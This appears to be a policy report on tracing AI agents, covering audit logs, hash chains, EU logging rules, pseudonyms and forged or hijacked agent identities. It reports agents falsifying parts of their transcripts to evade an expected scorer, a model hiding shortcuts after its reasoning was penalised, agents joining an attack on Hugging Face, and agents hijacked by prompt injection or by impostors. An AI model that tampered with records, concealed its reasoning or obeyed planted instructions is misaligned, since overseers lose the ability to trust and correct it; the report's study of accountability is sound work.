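In OpenAI's evaluation, for example, many agents used the same credentials for the internal server that supplied them with software. A log based on those credentials would have shown their activity as one user's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work in early July.

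The cases so far suggest a list of what a useful audit trail would contain:

| What to record | Question it could answer | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The individual agent behind each action | Which of many copies did it? | OpenAI's agents shared credentials |
| The agent's instructions, with every change and its author | Did the operator or the agent write this line? | MJ Rathbun's instruction not to stand down |
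| The vendor and model used for each call | Whose logs should investigators search? | MJ Rathbun used several vendors |
| Each outside action, with its time and target | Did this agent send these requests? | The price monitor |
| Every message and approval from a person | What did the operator know, and when? | MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack |

Who keeps the records matters just as much. The operator can keep the most complete log, because only the operator sees everything the agent does. But an operator who expects a complaint has a reason to delete the log, and one who is merely embarrassed may shut down the whole machine. The agent may also have access to a log stored on the same system. Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal to store the log separately from the agent would help limit that access, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest operator who controls both.

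Investigators are better off when different parties each hold a partial record. The vendor has the model calls, the counterparty has the requests it received, and a bank may have the payments. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack without the attacker's help because it had kept its own log. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account so that a public record would survive whatever the operator did.

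Keeping records for longer makes it easier to trace a harmful act, but the records also contain a good deal about the people the agent works for. OpenAI's investigation suggests that a few weeks is too short. It found that agents had first written an unexpected file to the internal server on 20 April, three months before anybody connected OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face. If its logs had gone back only thirty days, OpenAI would have missed the first two months of this activity, including when agents learned to exchange messages through the server. An operator could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping a bare list of actions and times for longer than the full text of what the agent read and wrote.

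### A log that exposes changes

An operator can make a log harder to alter unnoticed by linking its entries in a *hash chain*. Each entry gets a short fingerprint, which a hash function H computes from the entry itself and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h(n) = H(record n, h(n−1))

Suppose the price monitor's log records 40 baskets filled in the first minute, 900 in the second and 15 in the third. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand, so H here is the remainder after dividing 31 × (baskets) + 17 × (previous fingerprint) by 997, starting from a previous fingerprint of 0.

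| Entry | Baskets | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 31 × 40 + 17 × 0 = 1,240 | 243 |
| 2 | 900 | 31 × 900 + 17 × 243 = 32,031 | 127 |
| 3 | 15 | 31 × 15 + 17 × 127 = 2,624 | 630 |

After the shop complains, the operator changes the 900 to 90. An investigator who repeats the calculation for the second entry now gets 939, which does not match the 127 in the log. If the operator replaces the 127 with 939, the second entry matches, but the third now gives 476 instead of 630. The investigator would also notice if the operator removed the second entry, because the third would then give 608.

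The operator could then replace the 630 with 476. All three fingerprints would be consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the operator's control has a copy of the original last fingerprint. An investigator who knows it was 630 will see that the log is not the original. The operator could probably find another set of numbers that also ends in 630 with this simple H, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

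The same outside copy is needed if the operator deletes the last entry, because the remaining two, with fingerprints 243 and 127, still form a valid chain and contain no sign of a third.

An operator can create outside copies by sending the latest fingerprint every minute or so to another organisation, such as one that runs a transparency log. The organisation does not need to see the entries. Entries made after the last copy are unprotected, so an operator who sends a fingerprint once a day could still delete several hours of records without being detected.

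A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the agent filled 900 baskets and its software recorded 90, the fingerprints would be 243, 939 and 476 from the beginning, and they would match every outside copy. The shop's own records would expose the false entry. The chain can also reveal that an entry is missing, but it cannot restore it. With a hash chain, the two supporters in Munich could have proved that the police video was incomplete, but they would not have had the missing footage.

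### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties to keep such logs, but they cover only "high-risk" AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also include AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

Three articles of the Act deal with logs. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and monitor how the system works. The article does not list what each entry must contain for most systems. However, logs from systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked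 the result.

Article 19 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 places a similar duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The operator of an AI agent could be the provider, the deployer or both, depending on whether it built the agent or bought it.

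None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, an association of the European leasing industry, reports that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

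Six months of logs would have been enough to reconstruct the OpenAI incident. But a price monitor, a shopping assistant or an agent that writes code for volunteers would not normally count as high-risk, so the duties would probably have made no difference in the cases described here. The three articles also do not require a hash chain or an outside copy, so an operator could comply with them and still be the only party that knows whether its log is complete.

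### Punishing an agent for what it writes down

An agent's written reasoning is often the most revealing part of its log, as with the purchasing agents that mentioned a regulation before recommending a supplier who broke it. An accident at Google suggests that punishing or retraining an agent whenever its reasoning shows that it knowingly broke a rule can ruin this record.

On 13 October 2026, Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

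The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for solving a task in a forbidden way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents extensively researched how to tamper with the transcripts, and that about 7% of those examined contained some falsified parts, though always on a small scale. Unlike Google's model, these agents were responding to a penalty they only expected.

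Reading an agent's log once, after an incident, does not change how the agent behaves. But if an operator repeatedly uses the reasoning in the logs to train or select agents, it may end up with agents that write down less. Police officers who can choose when to record present a similar problem, but an operator can shape thousands of agents at once. It would be safer to base penalties on records that the agent does not write, such as a shop's order records and a bank's payment records, and to use the reasoning only to find out what went wrong.

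## What do identifiers and logs reveal about the people behind agents?

Tracing harmful acts takes some privacy away from the people involved, and police officers object to name tags for this reason. In the United States, this objection has also become an argument for hiding officers' faces.

### The case for masked officers

Officers of the US immigration agency ICE wear masks "to prevent doxing", according to ICE's *Immigration Enforcement Frequently Asked Questions*. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, usually so that others can harass them. In a June letter to Congress that gave no figures, Secretary of Homeland Security Mullin (2026) wrote that assaults and threats had also increased significantly, and that ICE therefore does not discourage face coverings.

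Doxxing does happen. In August 2025, three women followed an ICE agent home from a federal building in Los Angeles. They livestreamed the pursuit and posted the agent's address on Instagram, according to the charges in the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Charges Three Women with Following ICE Agent Home*. A jury convicted two of them of stalking, ABC7's *2 women found guilty of following ICE agent home from DTLA* (2026) reported. Houser, a former ICE chief of staff, told The Dispatch that doxxing had become "pretty prevalent", though he blamed deportation quotas for the anger behind it.

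A mask would probably not have protected the agent in Los Angeles, because the women followed a car. Masks may offer more protection against people who photograph an officer at work and then search for the face online.

The figures on assaults are more disputed. The department claimed an increase of 413%, then 500%, 700%, 830% and, by early August 2025, more than 1,000%, according to CPR's *Claims of huge rise in assaults against ICE drive responses* (2025). In November the department put the rise at 1,153%, based on 238 assaults on ICE officers since 21 January, compared with 19 in the same months of 2024.

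For the Los Angeles Times article *Attacks on ICE up 1,000%?*, Queally and Mejia checked court records in five federal districts where the government had carried out large immigration operations or threatened to send troops. Prosecutors there had filed 163 cases of assault on a federal officer, up 26% from 129. In just over half of the cases, the officer was not physically injured. Another 26 incidents caused a serious injury or sent an officer for medical attention.

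The 26% figure covers all federal officers and counts only attacks that led to charges, so it can't be used to correct the 1,153% figure. The 2024 figure also includes charges over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which makes the increase look smaller. Assaults on ICE officers may well have risen by much more than 26%. But immigration officers dealt with far more people in 2025, so the risk in each encounter must have risen less than the number of assaults. The department ignored requests for a full list of the assaults. It also claimed an 8,000% increase in death threats without giving a breakdown or a time period, according to The Washington Times (2025).

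Even an accurate count of assaults would show little about the effect of masks. The Legal Defense Fund's *Masked, Armed ICE Agents Making Arrests are Perpetuating a Culture of Fear* points out that the department has not clearly explained how a mask would prevent an assault. Masks may sometimes provoke assaults. Prosecutors charged Andrea Velez with assaulting an ICE officer in Los Angeles, but her lawyer said masked men had run at her and she had held up her work bag because she thought they were abducting her. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

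Human Rights Watch's *US* (2025) accepts that officers may sometimes hide their identity, but only where this is necessary and proportionate to a particular safety concern. A gang's threat against an officer might justify it. The organisation does not consider a general reference to doxxing sufficient, because masking every officer by default obstructs the investigation of abuses, and the United States has a duty to ensure that abuses are investigated.

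Brandenburg's riot police wear a number instead of a name on their uniforms. This compromise addresses most of the concern about doxxing and reduces accountability much less than a mask alone does.

### What a shared identifier gives away

Police officers have to accept some loss of privacy because they exercise public power. The same reasoning applies to an agent that decides welfare claims for a city. A company that uses an agent to monitor prices has only a modest claim to secrecy, since company registrations are already largely public. But many agents act for private people, who hold no public job and have no power over the websites they visit.

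Flanagan lists tasks a person might give an agent, including managing a medical condition, finding affordable housing and looking for a new contract without telling current clients. An agent's request can reveal more than an ordinary visit to a website. For example, an airline might learn that a passenger wants a cheap flight that suits a particular illness and is travelling to a job interview they are keeping from their employer.

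Suppose Ana, who bought the kettle earlier, uses an agent that shows the same identifier, 7731, to every website:

| Website | What it knows about agent 7731 |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Ordered a treatment for depression, for delivery to Ana's name and address |
| Job board | Looked for nursing jobs at any hospital except one |
| Political group | Signed up for news of a protest |

Only the pharmacy knows Ana's name. If the three websites combine their records, or sell them to the same data broker, the number 7731 connects all three rows. The job board then learns Ana's name and that she has depression, and the political group learns where she lives.

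Removing her name from the pharmacy's records would help less than one might expect. Suppose the websites can tell that agent 7731's user lives in a town of 20,000 adults, where 1 in 100 take this treatment, 1 in 50 are looking for nursing jobs and 1 in 40 follow the political group. If these facts are unrelated to one another, the expected number of people who match all three is

20,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 0.1

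If one person matches, probably nobody else does. A colleague who can recognise Ana from two of these facts would learn the third.

China's national identity system for AI agents has this weakness at the agent level. Each agent has a public identifier that is the same everywhere, so services can combine their records on it, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper by the system's builders, acknowledges. The records don't name anyone, but those of an agent that books one household's appointments may still reveal which household it serves. AI may also make it easier to identify people from such records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines whether AI agents can work out on their own who someone is from anonymised records, a risk that earlier privacy tests did not directly measure.

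### A different label for every website

A pairwise pseudonym would take away the shared number. The usual method is a *keyed hash*, a fingerprint that nobody can calculate without a secret key. Ana's identity provider, which could be her agent's operator or a registry, calculates

label = HMAC(secret key, website's name + Ana's account number)

HMAC is a standard keyed hash function. With shortened and invented results, the labels might be:

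| Website | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | c41f | c41f |
| Job board | 09ba | 09ba |
| Political group | e7d2 | e7d2 |

Each website recognises its returning visitor, but the labels contain nothing that connects c41f to 09ba.

The provider needs a secret key because, with an ordinary hash, the pharmacy could combine the job board's name with every possible account number and calculate all the labels. A laptop could do this for ten million accounts in less than a minute. *Messages 2.1.1.1.1*, a discussion about a draft of the OpenID Connect sign-in standard, therefore proposed that only the provider should be able to reverse a label. The standard's example adds a secret value to an ordinary hash. In *Core 8.1*, Dzhuvinov suggested pointing developers to HMAC instead, because some were copying the example exactly.

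Whoever holds the key can trace a label to an account by recalculating the label for every account until one matches. This is useful to a court, but also to anyone who steals the key. The provider could replace a stolen key, but then every label would change and every agent would lose its reputation.

The provider may also learn which websites Ana's agent visits, because it needs their names to calculate the labels. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for secure information technology, therefore treats privacy from the websites and privacy from the provider as separate goals. Ana's own device could calculate the labels instead, or the provider could use cryptographic methods to calculate them without seeing the websites' names, but either option makes the system more complicated.

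The websites must also have no other way to match their records. Ana's email address, delivery address, card number and perhaps her IP address would match them as well as 7731 does. So would a public key, if her agent has its own and signs its requests with it on every website. An operator can avoid this by signing all its customers' requests with one key, because a label shared by a million people reveals very little about any of them. If something goes wrong, the website can still give the operator a session number.

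The US standards agency's definition, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers*, leaves another gap by making an exception for websites with a demonstrated relationship and an operational need to match their users. A large company might argue that the exception covers its pharmacy and its advertising business.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

A pharmacy may need to know that an adult authorised the order, which a pseudonym doesn't show. Ana's bank could give her agent a credential with her name, birth date and spending limit, but the pharmacy doesn't need all of that.

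*Selective disclosure* lets the agent show only part of a credential. The bank combines each fact with its own random number, calculates a fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints. The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing the facts from the fingerprints. The agent gives the pharmacy the signed list, the fact "over 18" and that fact's random number. The pharmacy recalculates the fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the bank's signature, without seeing the name or birth date.

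This needs little computing, but the signed list is itself a unique string. If the agent shows the same list to two websites, the websites can match it just as they matched 7731. The bank can prevent this by issuing a batch of credentials, one for each website.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the pharmacy confirm that a statement is true without seeing the list or any other data behind it. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) gives the example of someone who proves that they are over 18 without revealing their birth date. For Ana's order, the statement could be "A bank on your approved list has verified an adult, and that adult has authorised this agent to spend up to $50." The agent's software uses the credential to calculate a proof, and the pharmacy checks the proof with the bank's public key. A new proof for the next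 website would look unrelated to the first.

The pharmacy still has to trust the bank's checks. If the proof reveals which bank signed the credential, and that bank has only a few hundred customers, the proof narrows down who Ana might be.

Calculating the proof can take a lot of computing power, especially when agents pass authority to other agents. According to *PCC* (2026), a proposal for delegated anonymous credentials, each step in the chain adds computation in designs where the proof grows with the chain. If Ana's agent pays an outside service to calculate the proof, the service can learn the chain's length and structure, even though the pharmacy learns neither.

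### Who can open a pseudonym?

If nobody can find out who is behind a proof, Ana's privacy is well protected, but the victim of a fraudulent agent has nobody to sue. *Escrow* is a compromise in which a third party keeps a record linking the proof to a person and reveals it only under agreed conditions. Hadfield and colleagues propose a neutral party that would disclose all or part of the data only through due legal process after an agent has caused harm.

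China's system divides the link between two government bodies:

| | Person's name | Reference number | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know |
| State Information Center | Doesn't know | Knows | Knows |
| Website | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |

The ministry checks a person's identity, including their face, and gives the State Information Center a reference number but no name. The center then links this number to the person's agents. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the center to reveal the reference number and then orders the ministry to reveal the matching name. A hacker or corrupt employee with access to only one body's records could not link a name to an agent.

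*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that both bodies belong to the same state, which can order both to cooperate, and that no technical barrier stops an improper order. The system does not notify people who are traced. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace, because the overseer would then hold both halves. The center can also see which agents belong to the same person and disable them all without knowing the person's name. The builders had not decided which agencies may request this or how someone could appeal.

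Another design splits a cryptographic key among several parties, so that a trace requires the agreement of, for example, three out of five. The builders concede that this would protect better against abuse. But the parties would have to manage keys for a whole country, a legitimate trace would fail if too few of them were available, and the state would probably appoint them all. Courts, data-protection authorities and civil-liberties groups might be more independent key holders, if a government would accept them.

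| Method | Whom Ana must trust | Main cost | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise pseudonym | Whoever holds the key | Websites cannot easily warn one another about a bad agent | Addresses, card numbers, IP addresses |
| Selective disclosure | The issuer | A fresh credential for each website | The issuer's name, and a signature if the agent reuses it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The issuer and the proof software | More computing, especially for long chains | Time of the request, IP address, perhaps the issuer |
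| Escrow | Those who hold the link and those who can order its release | Oversight, and a legal process for every victim | Her name, if the holders or the authorities abuse their power |

These methods work best together. For most purchases, I favour using a pairwise pseudonym with proof of payment and keeping the link to a person in escrow.

### Logs as a store of personal data

The log of what Ana's agent did may identify her despite a good pseudonym. Operators often need to share such logs, for example with an outside engineer looking for a fault. The obvious precaution is to delete names first.

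In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 240 runs of automated data-processing workflows with invented customers. They had planted a fault in 210 of the runs, such as returning the wrong customer's records. They prepared several versions of each log, then tested whether a program could use each version to repair the fault and whether an attacker could use it to pick out the right customer from 32 candidates.

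| Version of the log | Correct result after repair (of 210) | Attacker singled out the customer (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns such as email addresses removed | 140 | 225 |
| Fields with customer details removed | 140 | 221 |
| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

Deleting names kept the repair program from checking whether the records belonged to the customer who had asked for them, but the attacker could still identify the customer from details the deletion had missed, such as an encoded email address in a notification. Pseudonyms worked better because the program only needed to check whether two entries concerned the same customer.

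However, the zero in the last row is a best case, because Xu and colleagues had written the pseudonym software for the kinds of identifier in their data. The logs also showed how many records the workflow had selected for the customer. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version of the log the operator shared. Removing certain counts from another version stopped this attack without harming the repairs. Similarly, someone who knows that Ana spent $117.40 at 14:03 could find her in a shopping agent's log that contains no names.

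Keeping less data and limiting who can read it is therefore safer. An operator could record every search and require two employees to approve access to the full text. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and people can ask for a copy or, in many cases, for deletion. The law still applies to data stored under a pseudonym if the organisation can link it back to a person.

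Deletion seems to conflict with a hash chain, which exists to expose missing entries. An operator can reconcile them by storing each entry separately and chaining only its fingerprint:

f(n) = H(entry n, random number n)

h(n) = H(f(n), h(n−1))

If Ana asks for deletion, the operator erases the entry and its random number but keeps f(n). Investigators can still check the chain and see that an entry existed, but they cannot recover its contents. An operator could abuse this by deleting evidence and blaming a privacy request, so it should also have to record why it deleted each entry.

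A legal order can override a promise to delete logs. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. In China's system, websites keep a record of each verified call, and the builders say these records are available for legal demands. Never collecting the data is probably the best protection against such orders, because the operator then has nothing to hand over.

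### Compulsory IDs and surveillance

Civil-liberties advocates have reason to fear that a government would also use a system for tracing harmful agents to trace its critics. In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the Trump administration, alleging that it had used grand jury subpoenas to identify anonymous social media users who criticised ICE, according to Common Dreams' *ACLU Sues Over Secretive Trump Administration Effort to 'Unmask' Online ICE Critics* (2026). The alleged subpoenas concerned ordinary accounts, but if people posted through agents with compulsory IDs, a government could demand their names from a single registry. That registry would also attract hackers, as South Korea's data breach showed.

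People who can be identified may stay silent even if nobody traces them, though the evidence from South Korea's real-name law was mixed. Nobody seems to have measured whether people avoid using an identifiable agent for medical or political questions.

A voluntary system can also become compulsory. No law required people to link their agents to China's system when its builders described it, but they expected growing pressure to do so as more services demanded verification. China's standards authority separately plans to make its standards for agent identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). The builders acknowledge that a hostile reader could describe their design as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They answer that escrow is defensible only where courts credibly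 constrain the authorities, and they do not claim that China meets this condition.

Hadfield and colleagues would make identification requirements depend on the risk. People show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, an agent might have to identify the person behind it before it opens an account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials, but not before it reads a news article. Governments could also require registration only for agents run by companies and public bodies, although this would not have covered MJ Rathbun, whose operator seems to have been a private individual.

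This answers much of the objection, but the rules would also have to consider volume, because the price monitor that jammed a shop was doing something that looked low-risk. A shop could serve a modest number of anonymous requests and ask for a pairwise pseudonym only from agents that send more. Human visitors could lose privacy too, because a website that treats agents differently may make people prove that they are not agents.

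Websites may also ask for more than the law requires, since a name is valuable to them and easy to request. The rules for China's national authentication service bar platforms that use it from demanding the user's actual identity. A risk-based law elsewhere would need a similar limit, or low-risk agents could still end up identifying their users.

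## Can an identifier be forged, stolen or misused?

The masks that protect immigration officers from doxing also make the officers easier to imitate. In October 2025 the FBI warned US police forces about criminals posing as ICE officers. Cameron and Haskins's *FBI Warns of Criminals Posing as ICE, Urges Agents to ID Themselves* reported that the impersonators had committed robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults in several states. Some wore shirts or jackets with an ICE label, according to ABC7's *FBI warns of people impersonating ICE agents to commit violent crimes* (2025).

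There seems to be no good count of these crimes. *ICE Fraud and Abuse* (Attariwala, McTernan and Ghura, 2026) mentions that some news outlets found more incidents in 2025 than in the previous four presidential terms combined, but reporters may also have looked harder that year. The Federal Trade Commission received nearly 2,000 complaints about immigration scams in 2025, up from about 960 a year between 2021 and the 2024 election (Roy, D'Annunzio and McSwane, 2026, *Immigration Scams Surged as Trump’s Sweeps Lured Desperate People to Eager Defrauders*). Those complaints cover fake lawyers as well as fake officers. One woman paid nearly $10,000 to a sham legal adviser, who arranged a five-minute video hearing with a man in a green uniform bearing a government insignia.

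In the worst recent case, which did not involve ICE, Vance Boelter disguised himself as a police officer and went to the home of John Hoffman, a Minnesota state senator, early on 14 June 2025. He knocked repeatedly and said he was from the police. The Hoffmans noticed his facemask only after they had opened the door, according to the Justice Department. Boelter shot and severely wounded Hoffman and his wife. He also killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband. He pleaded guilty to all federal charges in June 2026, and the state charges against him include impersonating a police officer, according to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office.

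A visible number on his chest would only have made Boelter a more convincing impostor. A badge that the public cannot check lends authority to anyone who copies it. Removing masks would help somewhat, and most people in Wong's survey thought a masked figure was more likely to be an impostor, but an impostor can also show his face. The FBI asked officers to cooperate with people who want to verify an officer's identity, for example by letting them call a local police station. A call works better than a badge because the answer comes from someone other than the person at the door, as long as the caller looks up the station's phone number independently.

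### Five ways an agent's identity can fail

A shop can check an agent's digital signature in a fraction of a second, which is much easier than calling a police station to verify an officer's identity. But a valid signature proves only that the signer controls a key, not good conduct or the user's intent.

| Failure | What signatures prevent | What they do not prevent | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
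| False self-declared label | Posing as an operator that signs its requests | Lying about the agent's purpose, or posing as a person's browser | Outside checks, watching behaviour |
| Stolen signing key | Altering the signed parts of a genuine request | New requests that the thief signs | Short-lived keys, revocation, hardware-held keys |
| Credential lent or sold | Use by people the holder has not helped | Use by anyone the holder helps | Limits on issue, penalties for the holder |
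| Genuine agent hijacked | Altering the signed parts of its requests on the way | Harmful requests that the agent itself signs | Narrow authority, fresh approval for risky acts |
| One operator with many identities | Taking over someone else's identity | Registering more of one's own | Limits on issue, linking agents to one person or company |

Operators have a good reason to use false labels, because honest labels make their service worse. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five websites refused an agent that declared itself to be an AI. Most of these refusals were not mentioned in any published policy, and they stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. On most of the affected pages, the refusal also changed what the agent told its user.

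An operator with its own key can also sign a false statement of purpose, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out. The paper compares the problem to email spam, and expects authentication to stop casual cheats while pushing more capable ones towards methods that take more resources. It suggests watching for behaviour that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as an agent that claims to answer one person's questions but downloads far more than one person could use. This monitoring would be harder to evade, but the necessary systems don't exist on the scale of the web, and they would involve a good deal of surveillance. A signature also doesn't show that an AI is involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026).

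Agents can also be fooled about who is giving them orders. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an impostor copied the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed that the fixed account number was different and refused to obey. In a separate conversation, it relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and agreed to delete files and hand over control. Like the Hoffmans, it could in principle have checked reliably who was giving the orders, but did not.

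*AI Identity* (2026) notes that a token tied to the agent's key, like the one from Ana's bank, is useless to a thief who has only the token. But a thief who also has the private key can sign anything with it.

Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a key is stolen at a random moment and nobody notices, a 90-day key remains useful for another 45 days on average, and a one-day key for 12 hours. Short lifetimes help only if the thief has lost access to the operator's computer, since otherwise they can steal the next key too. Revoking the key is faster once somebody notices the theft, but a shop that saved the operator's list of keys that morning may accept the stolen one until it downloads the list again. The operator can also keep the key in a chip that signs requests without releasing the key. A thief then cannot carry the key away, though one who controls the computer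 may still be able to make the chip sign. *SAGA* (2025), a design for governing agents, limits the damage with tokens that expire after a set time or number of requests.

These protections do little if the rightful holder takes part in the misuse. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper on credentials that show their holder is a real person, predicts that without limits on their use, people will verify themselves to a service and then hand the account over to an AI. It cites a very uncertain estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. A limit of one account per person at each service would discourage selling, because sellers would give up their own access. Some people would still sell, especially at services they never use.

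An attacker can hijack an agent without stealing the operator's keys. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call such an agent a *confused deputy*. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the attacker in effect starts the act, but the agent carries it out with the user's authority. In the earlier example of Ana's gift card, every signature would be genuine.

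The same paper argues that filtering out malicious text treats only the symptom if the agent keeps too much authority, and that limiting its authority deals with only part of the cause. It seems sensible to ask the user again before any act that could do real damage. Ana's bank could require her approval before the agent pays a new recipient. The request should come directly from the bank, because a hijacked agent might describe the payment falsely. Such requests should also be rare, since people who have to approve every small purchase will probably stop reading them.

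The last failure in the table is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party pretends to be many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that registers many identities, which vouch for one another until the agent looks like a popular, well-reviewed business. The paper proposes limiting each person to one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. A reputation system could then count recommendations of a shop from 500 agents as one if all the agents belonged to the same person.

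Limiting the number of agents themselves is harder. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so methods of proving that somebody is a unique human do not work for software, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes. To limit what each person can obtain, somebody has to keep count. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a proof by Douceur that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority of some kind. The paper proposes that a government issuer check each person, who would then get a limited number of tokens for each website and period. The tokens would carry none of the person's details and websites could not link them, which would avoid some of the privacy problems of a registry. However, a limit per person may not stop somebody who sets up a new company for each new identity.

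### Signed phone calls

American phone companies have been signing calls for about five years under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. It is the best precedent for signed agents because it is large and many of the people it is meant to stop have found ways to use it.

Scammers often *spoof* a phone number, so that a call appears to come from a bank or a neighbour. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network signs a statement containing the caller's number, the company's own name and one of three grades, or *attestation levels*. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, defines the levels. The last column comes from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

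| Level | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | Yes | No | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No | 7.8% |

Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, and an A-level call was half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, so the grade is somewhat informative. But A-level calls are so common that they still include many robocalls. Out of every 10,000 calls, about 3,380 had an A, 570 a B and 800 a C. Multiplying by the rates in the table gives about 54 robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C, so around 39% of the graded robocalls had the highest grade. TransNexus sells robocall-prevention software, its data cover only its customers, and its robocall counts can include legal calls.

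The FCC quotes an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used a deepfake of President Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's own assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

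The cryptography worked in all these cases, but the check that should have come before the signature failed. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, and the technical standard lets each company decide what proves a customer's right to a number. Some also sell service through resellers, so they may not know who is calling. In August, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

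The industry body that governs the system has done little to punish companies that abuse it. According to the FCC, the body had never on its own initiative permanently withdrawn a company's authorisation to sign, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had withdrawn some after the FCC took action. In 2025 it withdrew 99 authorisations over unpaid fees, and 40 of those companies later paid and were reinstated, according to its own report (STI-GA, 2026).

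In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter vetting of companies before they can sign calls, and clearer rules for awarding an A. On 19 November it voted to tighten access to phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet-phone companies will need new certifications before they can get US numbers directly. The vote also barred several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access, according to Phillips (2026) in *Fed up with robocalls?*. It is too early to know whether these measures will reduce robocalls.

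Signatures have still made calls faster to trace to their source, according to the STI-GA, because they identify the company that put each call onto the network. Even when a call has an undeserved A, investigators can use the signature to find the company that gave it. Signing could likewise make AI agents easier to trace without making them more trustworthy.

### When "verified" means very little

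Suppose a shop receives requests from 10,000 agents and 200 of them, or 2%, are malicious. A registry gives a "verified" mark to 60% of the honest agents, since many small operators never apply. All of these numbers are invented. The share of verified agents that are malicious is

(m × b) ÷ (m × b + (1 − m) × h)

where m is the share of all agents that are malicious (0.02), h is the chance that an honest agent has the mark (0.6), and b is the chance that a malicious agent has it. The result depends heavily on b:

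| | Strict registry (b = 5%) | Lax registry (b = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents with the mark | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| Malicious agents with the mark | 10 | 180 |
| Malicious share of verified agents | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Malicious share of unverified agents | 4.6% | 0.5% |

With the lax registry, a verified agent is about six times as likely to be malicious as an unverified one. This can happen whenever bad actors want the mark more than honest operators do, which is plausible if it gets them past a shop's defences. Malicious agents make up 3.0% of verified agents but only 2% of all agents, so a shop that reads the mark as a good sign is slightly worse off than one with no information.

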